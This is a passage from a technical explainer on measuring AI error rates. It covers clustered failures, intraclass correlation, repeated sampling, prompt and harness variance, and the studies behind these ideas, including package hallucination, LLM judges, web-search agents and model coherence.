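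How much a clean result should reduce the odds depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay would want the hundredfold reduction. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. Under that limit, a clean result can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers need evidence other than a larger benchmark.

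Clustering makes a result with no failures more likely at any given harm rate, so it widens the range of rates that no feasible test can rule out. Suppose the 100,000 prompts are ten variations on each of 10,000 templates. If each template either always or never produces harm, the benchmark is equivalent to 10,000 independent trials, and the limit rises tenfold, to about 0.014%. If the correlation is instead 0.1 in the beta-binomial model, the limit rises only to about 0.002%.

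These limits hold only if trials are approximately independent and the scoring rule is fixed, as Kaur's formula requires. A stricter rule counts more outputs as harmful, which raises p and may make a category feasible to test. The harm rates in the table are assumed values, and the 100,000 figure is a judgement about budgets. A clean result is evidence about deployment only if the test prompts resemble real use.

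The sample sizes also do not apply to people or programs that actively search for failures. Kaur describes an attack procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts do at a 0.1% harm rate. A campaign counts as a single trial even if an expert sends a hundred messages, because the expert adapts each message to the last reply and the messages are therefore not independent tests.

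In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of counting failures. They use the growth of the highest probabilities with the number of queries to forecast risk in sets up to a thousand times as large as the test. This method gets more information from a test with few or no visible failures, but it can't reveal the risk from a kind of query that the test left out.

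### Right on average, too low in most audits

The cluster sample of 30 layouts gives an unbiased estimate. If many auditors used it on the model that always fails on 1% of layouts, their estimates would average 1%. But none of them would report 1%, because each failing layout adds ten errors and raises the estimate by 3.3 percentage points. About 74% of the auditors would report no errors, 22% would report an error rate of 3.3%, and nearly 4% would report 6.7% or more. If they each used 300 independent draws instead, 42% would report less than 1%, 23% would report exactly 1%, and 35% would report more than 1%.

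The distribution of estimates is *skewed*, with a few very high results balancing many low ones. This matters because a buyer usually sees one audit, not the average of many. If ten vendors sold this model and each commissioned its own audit, about seven could advertise a clean record. The other three would appear to have error rates at least three times the true rate.

### Finding a failing layout and measuring the error rate

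Clustering also has an advantage, since one failure shows the auditor where to look for more. Once an output from a layout has failed, the chance that another output from the same layout fails is

p + ρ(1 − p).

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the probability is 10.9%, so a follow-up check is about eleven times as likely to find an error as a check on a random invoice.

The same approach works for prompts that are only similar. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on two small models, first with five responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no failures in the first run, but 790 of these failed at least once in the second. The researchers ranked the prompts with no failures in the first run by their similarity to prompts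 that had already failed. The top tenth contained 2.4 times as many prompts that failed in the second run as a random tenth would have. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 1.7.

An automated judge scored the responses and agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200, so some of the hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater also warn that a low ranking does not show that a prompt is safe.

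In this experiment, five responses per prompt were enough to measure Qwen's average failure rate on the benchmark, but far too few to list the prompts that can go wrong. With thirty times as many responses per prompt, the measured rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts known to fail roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

For rare failures the comparison is reversed, and measuring the failure rate takes a larger sample than finding one failure. If 1% of layouts fail, an auditor needs to sample 299 layouts for a 95% chance of including at least one that fails, and one invoice from each is enough. Measuring that 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 9,900 layouts. For an error rate of 1 in 100,000, about 300,000 independent outputs give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*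 that estimating this rate with a standard error one tenth of the rate takes about 10 million outputs.

An auditor can't simply average follow-up checks in with the original sample. Suppose the auditor checks one invoice from each of 300 layouts, finds three errors, then checks 20 more invoices from each of the three failing layouts and finds all 60 wrong. The pooled error rate is 63 in 360, or 17.5%, while the original sample gives 1%. The company can use the extra checks to find what to fix, but the auditor should either leave them out of the estimate or reweight them, as survey statisticians do in adaptive cluster sampling.

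Kim and colleagues use such weights to measure rare errors with fewer model calls. They took templates for school arithmetic problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Their algorithm draws values more often if they appear in problems the model gets wrong. If a problem is drawn ten times as often as it would be in a uniform sample, an error on it counts one tenth as much, which keeps the estimate right on average. In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many model calls to reach the same precision.

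Other methods produce examples of a failure without measuring how common it is. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of sampling a model's transcripts given that a chosen behaviour, such as profanity, has occurred. Some train the model on responses that show the behaviour, while others write a system prompt to bring it out. A developer can study the transcripts to learn what a failure looks like, but can't use their number to estimate its rate in ordinary use, because every transcript is meant to contain the behaviour.

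The reweighting method also needs a failure to start from. When a batch contains no failures, Kim and colleagues' algorithm leaves its sampling distribution unchanged. They excluded the template and model combinations whose failures were too rare to detect within their budget.

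## Experiments that ask a model the same thing many times

An auditor can measure the intraclass correlation ρ by sending each input to the model several times. Some errors occur on every call, and others occur only once.

Spracklen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), a study of software packages that models invent. They repeated prompts that had already led a model to recommend one. Some of the invented names came back on every repeat, and others never reappeared. The persistent names are riskier because an attacker can register one and publish malicious code under it.

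### Ten verdicts on the same answer

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters to accept or reject candidate answers to reasoning questions. The models usually saw a reference answer as well. Human annotators had already decided the correct verdicts. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgments across the seven models.

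Of the 250 items, 150 came from a benchmark in which half the candidate answers are correct. On these items, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten ratings of one item therefore carried as much information about a model's error rates as 1.07 to 1.81 ratings of separate items. The 1,500 ratings for each combination were equivalent to roughly 160 to 270 independent ones.

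To calculate ρ, Zhang and Martinez first separated the items with correct candidate answers from the items with incorrect ones. Within each group they took the share of an item's ten ratings that accepted the answer, then compared the variance of these shares with the variance that independent ratings would produce. Suppose a model accepts incorrect answers 20% of the time. If its ratings were independent, the share accepted out of ten would have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8/10 = 0.016. If the observed variance is 0.131, the design effect is 0.131/0.016, or 8.2, and

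ρ = (8.2 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.8.

Correct and incorrect answers have to be analyzed separately because a good judge accepts the former and rejects the latter. If the two groups were combined, a judge that never made a mistake would have a ρ of 1, since each item's ten ratings would match and the two kinds of item would get opposite ratings. That ρ would reflect the judge's accuracy and give no information about its errors. When the groups were combined, the two models that reason by default appeared much more correlated than the other five, but this difference disappeared within the groups.

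An auditor who wants one overall error rate scores each verdict as right or wrong, so accuracy alone no longer inflates ρ, but any difference in error rate between correct and incorrect answers does raise it. With the benchmark's own prompt, the smallest model wrongly accepted 79% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 12% of correct ones. Including that difference would raise its ρ from 0.885 to about 0.94.

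As with invoices that share a layout, calling the model more times cannot raise the effective number of ratings per item above 1/ρ. The extra calls average out the model's random choices, but they do not make a hard item representative of the other items.

| Model | ρ | Worth of 3 calls | Worth of 10 calls | Worth of 20 calls | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
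| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.804 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 0.885 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

The figures are numbers of independent ratings per item, all for the benchmark's own prompt. Zhang and Martinez measured ρ with ten calls and calculated the other columns from it. Across all 42 settings, which include a harder set of 100 items, the ceiling ranges from 1.04 to 3.13. The ceiling does not apply if an evaluator cares only about these particular items, because the choice of items is then not a source of error.

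The correlation showed no clear relation to model size. With the benchmark's own prompt, the two highest values came from models with 1 billion and 26 billion parameters. The models' own difficulty ratings were also poor predictors of which items would be hard for them. One of the prompts asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and for four of the six models with usable data, these ratings accounted for less than 15% of the excess variance. One model rated all 250 items as 1 or 2.

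These values come from a single marking task, and Zhang and Martinez do not claim that they apply to other tasks or to proprietary models. Mistakes in the human labels may also inflate the values. If an annotator marked a correct answer as incorrect, a model that rightly accepts it ten times appears to make the same error ten times. The researchers found some labels that were hard to adjudicate, but they did not check the labels systematically.

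High correlation also limits how much a majority vote improves accuracy. Zhang and Martinez simulated a judge that wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. A single rating was right about 86% of the time. A majority of ten was right 99.6% of the time when the ratings were independent, but only 88.5% at a ρ of 0.5. At a ρ of 0.9, ten ratings did no better than one. Correlated ratings also make the usual statistical method for estimating error rates without human labels unreliable. In these data, it always underestimated the total error rate.

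### One model's score and the gap between two models

Wang reports that, across many benchmarks, the noise from resampling a model's answers usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. This seems to contradict the correlations above. For a single model, it would mean a ρ below 0.5, since ρ is the share of the variance between questions.

The result, however, concerns the difference in score between two models that answer the same questions. Write θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) for their failure probabilities on question x. The choice of questions then contributes

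variance of (θ_A − θ_B) = variance of θ_A + variance of θ_B − 2 × covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

If both models do badly on the same questions, the covariance term cancels most of the two variance terms. A benchmark that happens to contain too many hard questions lowers both scores and barely changes the gap between them. The noise from resampling does not cancel, because it is independent between the two models, so the variances of their sampling noise add.

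The single-model split follows from a curve that Wang fitted to the data. Wang modeled the chance of a correct answer as varying from question to question according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the AI model's average accuracy. The variance of this distribution is p(1 − p)/2, exactly half the total variance of a single score, so ρ is 0.5. Wang also assumes that two models of similar accuracy have the same chance of success on each question. At 50% accuracy, the variances per question are as follows.

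| Quantity | Variance from the choice of questions | Variance from resampling |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Difference between two models' scores | 0 | 0.25 |

A worked example in the same paper gives a similar answer. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models with about 50% accuracy is about 6 percentage points if the analysis ignores the pairing. Averaging many answers per problem lowers this to about 4 points. The share of variance between questions is the ratio of the squares of these errors, which is near one half (the published figures are rounded), at the bottom of the range that Zhang and Martinez measured on their balanced benchmark. Wang also found that better models tend to have success rates closer to 0 or 1 on individual questions, which would put their ρ above 0.5.

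The value of repeated answers therefore depends on whether the evaluator is comparing models or estimating one model's error rate. In the HumanEval example, a paired comparison with one answer per problem has a standard error of about 4 points, and averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 1 and 2. For a single model's error rate with a ρ of 0.5, unlimited averaging reduces the standard error by only 29%. The gain in comparisons can be even larger. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from the choice of questions was about one sixth of the standard error from resampling.

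The split also changes with temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions added more noise than resampling at a temperature of 0.2 and less at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. An auditor who uses a ρ from an earlier experiment should therefore check that the temperature matches.

### Agents with web search

An agent that searches the web and uses tools can vary between attempts in more ways than a model that only marks an answer. A search may return different pages, or a tool may time out. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this variation on two benchmarks, mostly with 64 attempts per question. GAIA has 165 questions that require reasoning and tool use, at three levels of difficulty. The researchers also used 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires the agent to combine facts from several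 documents.

| Questions | GPT-4o error rate | GPT-4o ρ | GPT-5 error rate | GPT-5 ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | 77.3% | 0.561 | 37.7% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | 76.8% | 0.662 | 45.8% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | 93.4% | 0.304 | 55.8% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50) | 36.5% | 0.735 | 22.7% | 0.496 |

Both models in the table had web search. Even at the lowest correlation, 0.304, unlimited attempts at a question are worth no more than 3.3 independent ones. For GPT-5 on the easiest GAIA questions, the limit is 1.3.

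An agent that fails very predictably can have a low ρ, because ρ depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty as well as on how consistent the agent is. Mustahsan and colleagues read a high ρ as a sign of consistency and describe GPT-4o's results on level 3 as essentially unreliable. But GPT-4o failed nearly every level 3 question nearly every time, so there was little difference between questions to measure. From the published variances, two of its attempts at the same question would get different verdicts only about 9% of the time, compared with about 19% for GPT-5, whose ρ is twice as high.

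The paper also reports that ρ falls as the number of attempts grows. For GPT-5 on level 1, it fell from 0.797 with two attempts per question to 0.774 with 64. Most of the decline occurs because an average of two attempts is noisy, so averages vary more between questions than the true success rates do. Wang corrects for this extra variation by subtracting the within-question variance divided by the number of attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues instead attribute such declines to regression to the mean and recommend 8 to 32 attempts or more, depending on the task.

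With that correction, the figure for two attempts becomes 0.774, the same as the published value for 64. The corrected two-attempt figure is within about 0.01 of the 64-attempt figure in five of the six combinations of model and GAIA level. The exception is GPT-4o on level 3, where successes were rare. A few attempts per question may therefore be enough to measure ρ, if the auditor has enough questions and uses the correction.

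The precision of an estimated error rate depends far more on the number of questions than on the number of attempts. GPT-5 made 3,200 attempts at the 50 FRAMES questions. If these were independent, the 95% interval for its error rate would be about ±1.5 percentage points, but Mustahsan and colleagues report an interval of about ±8.5 points. They also calculate that, with 400 attempts in total and five times as much variance between questions as within them, four attempts at each of 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than forty attempts at each of 10.

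### Whether failures are systematic

Researchers have also used repeated sampling to debate how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would make the same kind of error every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures on hard tasks will more often look like industrial accidents, with no stable goal behind them.

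They divide a model's error on each question into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's typical answer and the correct one, and *variance* is the scatter of its answers around the typical one. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 means all its error comes from variation between its answers to the same question.

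The researchers took at least 30 answers per question from Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The variance share was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. This held for science questions, software tasks and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share tended to rise with model size.

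On GPQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice benchmarks, Hägele and colleagues varied the prompt, using ten different sets of example questions and taking three answers with each. If one set of examples always led a model to the same wrong answer and the other nine did not, that error would count partly as variance, even though it would recur every time the model got that prompt.

For plain right-or-wrong scores, the variance share has a simple relation to ρ. On a question with failure probability θ, the mean squared error is θ, which splits into a bias part θ² and a variance part θ(1 − θ). The average of θ(1 − θ) over all questions is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p), where p is again the error rate. Dividing by the average error, p, gives

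variance share of error = (1 − ρ)(1 − p).

Hägele and colleagues use a measure of this form for software tasks, scoring each unit test as passed or failed. In the invoice example, the variance share is 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.66. The share depends on accuracy as well as clustering. With clustering held at ρ = 0.5, it rises from 20% to 45% when the error rate falls from 60% to 10%.

Under the same formula, variance made up only about 5% of GPT-4o's error on GAIA level 3, even though its ρ there was the lowest in the table. For GPT-5, the share was 16%. From level 1 to level 3, the share fell for GPT-4o and rose slightly for GPT-5, so these data do not show that variance generally makes up a larger share of error on harder tasks.

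Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object to the measure on similar grounds in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version, in which the typical answer is very close to the model's most common answer. If the most common answer is correct, the bias is almost zero, and the question's whole error counts as variance, however rarely the model answers wrongly. Graham and colleagues ran the published code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options.

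| Correct answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Variance share (logarithms) | Variance share (squared errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The logarithmic version therefore gives a model that is right eight times out of nine a higher incoherence score than one that answers at random. Hägele and colleagues also report a version with squared errors and find similar trends. The last column shows the shares that version gives for the same invented answers, which have a milder form of the same problem.

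The measure is defensible if we read it as the share of error that repeated sampling could remove. A majority vote would correct nearly all the mistakes of a model that is right eight times out of nine on every question, but it would make a model that is wrong eight times out of nine even less accurate. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and the bias stayed the same. Calling this share "incoherence" is a problem because it suggests that a model with a higher value changes its answers more often.

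Over a set of questions, the logarithmic measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions ten times. The weaker model gives the same wrong answer every time on 50 questions and is right eight times out of ten on the other 50. It departs from its usual answer 100 times and is wrong 600 times, so its variance share is about 17%. The stronger model gives the same wrong answer every time on 10 questions and is right nine times out of ten on the other 90. It departs from its usual answer 90 times and is wrong 190 times, so its share is about 47%.

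Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the original data when they compared the smallest and largest models in three open-weight families on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. The variance share was higher for the largest model in two of the families. Four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, were lower for the largest model in all three. In those two families, the largest model changed its answers less often, but those changes accounted for a larger share of its errors. The rise in variance share with size is therefore poor evidence that larger models behave less consistently.

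The result about reasoning length is harder to dismiss. Graham and colleagues re-measured only the trend with model size. On GPQA, models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning. Lower accuracy tends to reduce the variance share, yet the share was higher on those questions. Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a much higher variance share, although accuracy was similar.

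This does not establish that longer reasoning causes the variation. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that allows a model to think for longer, slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong on that attempt. If so, repeated calls may be more useful on questions that produce unusually long reasoning than on those the model answers quickly, but the auditor would have to measure ρ separately on the long-reasoning questions.

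### Consistent answers that may be wrong

For their own experiment, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that a model should be able to answer without contradicting itself. In one, someone who has had four beers in two hours wants to hear that a ten-minute drive home is fine. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers so that a single speaker could not sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

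The 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test each held a single position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models with narrow extra training were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code spread its answers over the equivalent of 2.4 equally common positions per question, compared with about 1.06 for the standard models. It gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers when asked who it was.

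These percentages depend on the choice of questions, since Graham and colleagues excluded ambiguous ones and those on which a model might have no preference. A test with twenty answers can also miss rare departures. A model that takes a different position 1% of the time will appear fully consistent in 82% of such tests.

Graham and colleagues grouped compatible answers together without scoring them as right or wrong, so a model that told the driver to go ahead all 20 times would count as holding a single position. For an auditor estimating an error rate, those 20 answers would be one question's worth of evidence.

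## Where one model's errors concentrate: inputs, prompts and training data

Researchers can measure how strongly errors cluster by repeating calls, but they need to vary the input to find out which inputs the errors cluster on. Errors may be more common on inputs the model has learned less about. A shared prompt or an earlier mistake in the same conversation can also change the chance of error for many outputs at once.

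### One model, four programming languages

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight small open-weight models recommend software packages that do not exist. For each of four programming languages, they took the 1,000 most popular packages and had another model turn each package's description into a coding task. The model being tested then listed packages that would help with the task. A name counted as invented if it was in neither the language's public registry nor its standard library. The table gives the percentage of recommended names that were invented for each of four of the models.

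| Model | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12.6 | 10.2 | 24.4 | 44.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 | 14.6 | 28.2 | 18.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 7.6 | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 37.8 |

Suppose half the names come from Python tasks and half from Rust tasks. For DeepSeek-Coder, p is then 28.7%, the variance between languages is 0.161² = 0.026, and ρ is 0.026/0.205, or about 0.13. The same calculation for Mistral gives a ρ of 0.007. If an auditor draws whole single-language projects and checks 50 names from each, the gap between the languages alone produces a design effect of 7.2 for DeepSeek-Coder and 1.4 for Mistral. A value of ρ measured on one model may be badly wrong for another, even on the same tasks.

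Training data is the obvious explanation for DeepSeek-Coder's gap, since public code presumably contains much more Python than Rust. But Djire and colleagues did not measure what any model was trained on, and the languages differ in other ways. Each language's tasks came from its own packages, so the Rust tasks may be harder. Rust's registry is also smaller than Python's, so a made-up name is less likely to match a real package by chance and be counted as correct.

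Comparing models helps separate these explanations, because all the models were tested on the same tasks and registries. Mistral and Gemma invent about as many Python names as DeepSeek-Coder does, but their Rust rates are only about 6 points higher than their Python rates. Harder tasks and a smaller registry could account for those 6 points. The other 26 points of DeepSeek-Coder's gap probably come from something about that model.

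When the researchers added packages retrieved from the registry to the prompt, DeepSeek-Coder's rate fell to 9.4% for Python and 7.3% for Rust. Its trouble with Rust was therefore mostly in recalling which packages exist. Thin training data would cause that, but so could the later training to follow instructions. Distinguishing between these causes would require counting the Rust packages in the training data, or training two otherwise identical models on different amounts of Rust.

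Scoring mistakes can also concentrate on one input type. Earlier studies checked names against the registry alone, so they counted Python's built-in modules as invented. Correcting this lowered the average Python rate across the eight models from 32.3% to 24.7%, but the Ruby rate by only 2.2 points.

### Kinds of mistake and kinds of input

A model can also make the same few mistakes repeatedly. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) describes these mistakes with *prefix filters*, short programs that check an output as the model writes it and reject it if it matches a known pattern. One of their tests used MLIR, a language for building compilers.

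To learn the filters, the researchers had a model write 50 MLIR functions and ran the compiler on each. They sorted the failures into eight classes by the first error message. They then gave a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, the failures in each class alongside valid functions and had it propose filters. A filter had to catch some of the failures and reject at most 1% of the valid functions in both the first model's outputs and an outside collection. If a filter failed this check, they gave GPT-5.4-mini the reason and had it try again. They repeated the process for two more rounds, each time using new outputs that had passed the earlier filters.

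For Qwen2.5-7B, this produced 20 filters. On a separate set of outputs, all 20 together caught 74.2% of the model's errors, and the three most active caught 51.7% (95% interval 44.4% to 59.0%). One of those three, which only checks for three operators that do not exist in MLIR, caught about a third of the errors by itself.

This is strong evidence that a few mistakes account for most failures, but it gives no information about ρ. Every MLIR function came from the same prompt, which asked for any valid function, and separate calls with the same prompt fail independently even if a single mistake causes every failure. A repeated mistake affects the standard error only when some inputs trigger it more often than others.

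Another of the tests does show a link between errors and the input. Models had to summarise workplace dialogues without revealing private details, and the software restarted a summary whenever a filter caught a leak. Qwen2.5-7B kept leaking names when it summarised a few of the 50 test dialogues. For the worst dialogue, it generated an average of 2,139 tokens (pieces of text) per finished summary, compared with 143 across all dialogues when no filters were used.

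The patterns also differ between models. On MLIR, filters caught an average of 69.4% of errors from the model they were learned from and 24.4% of errors from the others. The gap was smaller for the summaries, at 83.4% and 68.1%, because all the models tended to leak names. The method needs many failures to learn from. Gemma 3 12B wrote valid TypeScript code 95% of the time, and the filters learned from its few failures caught only 4% of its errors. Kim and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for stronger models that fail rarely.

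Invented package names, by contrast, mostly did not repeat in *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which examined code from real ChatGPT conversations in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,984 distinct Python modules in that code, 285 were invented, and 210 of those appeared only once. The researchers then gave some of the same users' prompts to five newer models. These models invented 21 of the 325 distinct JavaScript packages they used, and each of the 21 appeared only once. The researchers conclude that newer models make one-off mistakes instead of repeatedly inventing the same package.

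The evidence for this is thin. The matching Python result is impossible as printed, since it reports 47 distinct invented names, of which 132 appeared only once. The study also pools the five models and uses only prompts that had originally led to insecure code. If each prompt went to each model once, a name that a model always invents for a particular prompt would still appear only once. Finding such names requires repeated calls, like those in the earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues.

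Errors can cluster strongly by input even when each invented name appears only once. A model could invent a different name for each unfamiliar task and never invent one for a common task. Khanmohammadi and colleagues saw signs of this in the older conversations, where invented names were more frequent on less common tasks and none of the modules that appeared in hundreds of code snippets was invented. An auditor estimating an error rate needs to know whether failures share a type of input, while whether they share a name matters more to an attacker or to a developer who wants to block the name.

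### A prompt shared by every output

Companies usually send every invoice with the same instruction. A different wording might make the model slightly more or less accurate on all of them. Suppose that sensible instructions for this job have error rates that vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An auditor who wants the average rate over such instructions, but tests only one, has drawn 1,000 invoices and a single instruction. The two sources of variance add up:

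variance of the estimate ≈ p(1 − p)/n + σ²/V,

where σ is the standard deviation between prompts and V is the number of prompts, each used on an equal share of the n invoices.

| Invoices checked | Prompts used | Standard error from invoices alone | Standard error including the choice of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.69 points | 1.21 points |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.07 points | 1.00 points |
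| 1,000 | 5 | 0.69 points | 0.82 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.69 points | 0.72 points |

When all outputs share a prompt, the whole sample is one cluster. The correlation this causes is only about 0.002 (0.0001/0.0475), but with 1,000 outputs the design effect is 3.1.

The auditor cannot estimate σ from a run with one prompt. If the prompt's wording adds a percentage point to the error rate, the sample looks like one from a slightly weaker model with an average prompt. Checking more outputs gives a more precise error rate for that wording but no information about other wordings. Even with two prompts, the auditor has only one difference from which to estimate σ.

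If the company will use exactly the prompt it tested, the standard error of 0.69 points is correct, because the effect of the prompt's wording is part of the error rate the company wants to know. The larger standard error applies to claims about the model in general, or to a product whose users write their own instructions.

Messing (2026) estimated σ in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* by running the same items under several prompts and fitting a statistical model with a separate variance for each source of variation. On MMLU, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt, and all the terms involving the prompt together made up 2.7% of the variance of the final score.

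That is a small share, but the evaluation used only 200 questions. The range suggests a standard deviation between wordings of roughly 0.7 points. With an error rate near 15%, the standard error from the choice of questions falls to 0.7 points at about 2,700 questions. In an evaluation with more questions than that and a single prompt, the wording would be the bigger source of uncertainty.

The share also depends heavily on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing tried a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting these as wrong would raise the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excludes this wording, arguing that prompts must ask for the same answer format to measure the same thing. That is reasonable for an exam-style benchmark, but people who use a model at work sometimes forget such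 instructions.

On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, other models judged whether each response was safe. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the combination of wording and judge contributed 12.4%. Changing the wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the shifts largely cancelled out when averaged across judges. They would not cancel out for an evaluator using a single judge.

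In another test, on matches from the Chatbot Arena website, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, the intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. With 100 matches, they contained that average more often because they were wider.

Agents have a larger version of the same problem because their *harness*, the software around the model, sets the system prompt, the tools and the order of steps. Messing analysed 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and estimated that scores vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points depending on how well the model and harness fit together.

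Prompts have a much greater effect when they differ in strategy. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses to each prompt from each model. The prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4.2% of the variance in how many ideas a response contained. These are shares of the variance of single responses, so they are not comparable with Messing's shares of the variance of an average.

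Much of the remaining variance in originality came from differences between the 12 models, which are irrelevant to someone studying just one model. The other sources are the prompt (36.4%), its interaction with the model (12.1%) and the variation between responses to the same prompt (10.6%). Two responses from one model to the same prompt share the first two components, so their correlation is on average 48.5/59.1, or 0.82. A hundred responses to one prompt therefore provide little more information about the model's originality across prompts than one response does.

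Most of that effect comes from the prompting strategy. Telling the model that it was extremely creative raised originality, while rephrasing the prompt, reordering it or adding spelling mistakes made little difference. The scores also measure originality, not error rates. Together, the two studies suggest that rewording a clear instruction shifts results slightly, while changing what it asks for shifts them much more.

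### Earlier errors in the same conversation

A language model reads the whole conversation so far before it writes the next piece of text. If an earlier mistake makes the next one more likely, the steps of a conversation or an agent's run are dependent, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

Errors cluster within single answers. The smaller of the two Qwen models that Djire and colleagues tested invented 63.1% of all the Rust names it listed, but the average share per prompt was 39.8%, because longer lists tended to contain a higher proportion of invented names. The totals don't show whether one invention led to the next or some tasks produced both long lists and many inventions. An auditor who sampled names would report a much higher error rate for this model than one who sampled prompts.

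Djire and colleagues also deliberately put errors into the context by collecting package names that other models had invented and asking each model to install and use them. Mistral's rate of invented names rose by an average of 47.8 percentage points, to between 46.6% and 76.6% depending on the language. Among the languages, Rust had the highest rate for five of the eight models under ordinary prompts, but the lowest for all eight when the prompt contained a fake name.

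This experiment overstates how far errors spread by themselves, because the prompts told the models to use the fake packages, and an answer that repeats the requested name counts as an invention. The result shows that models often accept a false premise from a user, which is different from building on their own mistakes.

The same study includes a closer test, a defence in which each model reviewed and revised its own list up to five times. The Python rate fell from 24.5% to 10.8% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 12.6% to 26.4% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Seeing its own errors can therefore help or hurt a model, at least when the prompt asks for a critique. Neither experiment compared two conversations that were identical except for one earlier mistake, which would isolate the effect.

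The standard error depends on the pattern of correlation between errors. Suppose an agent processes 20 invoices in one conversation, and it fails on 4% of invoices that follow a correct one and 24% of those that follow an error. Over a long conversation this gives an error rate of 5%, and the correlation between neighbouring invoices is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. The correlation between invoices two steps apart is 0.20², or 0.04, and it keeps shrinking with distance. The design effect for 20 invoices is about 1.5. If all 20 instead shared a difficult layout, with a correlation of 0.20 between every pair, the design effect would be 4.8.

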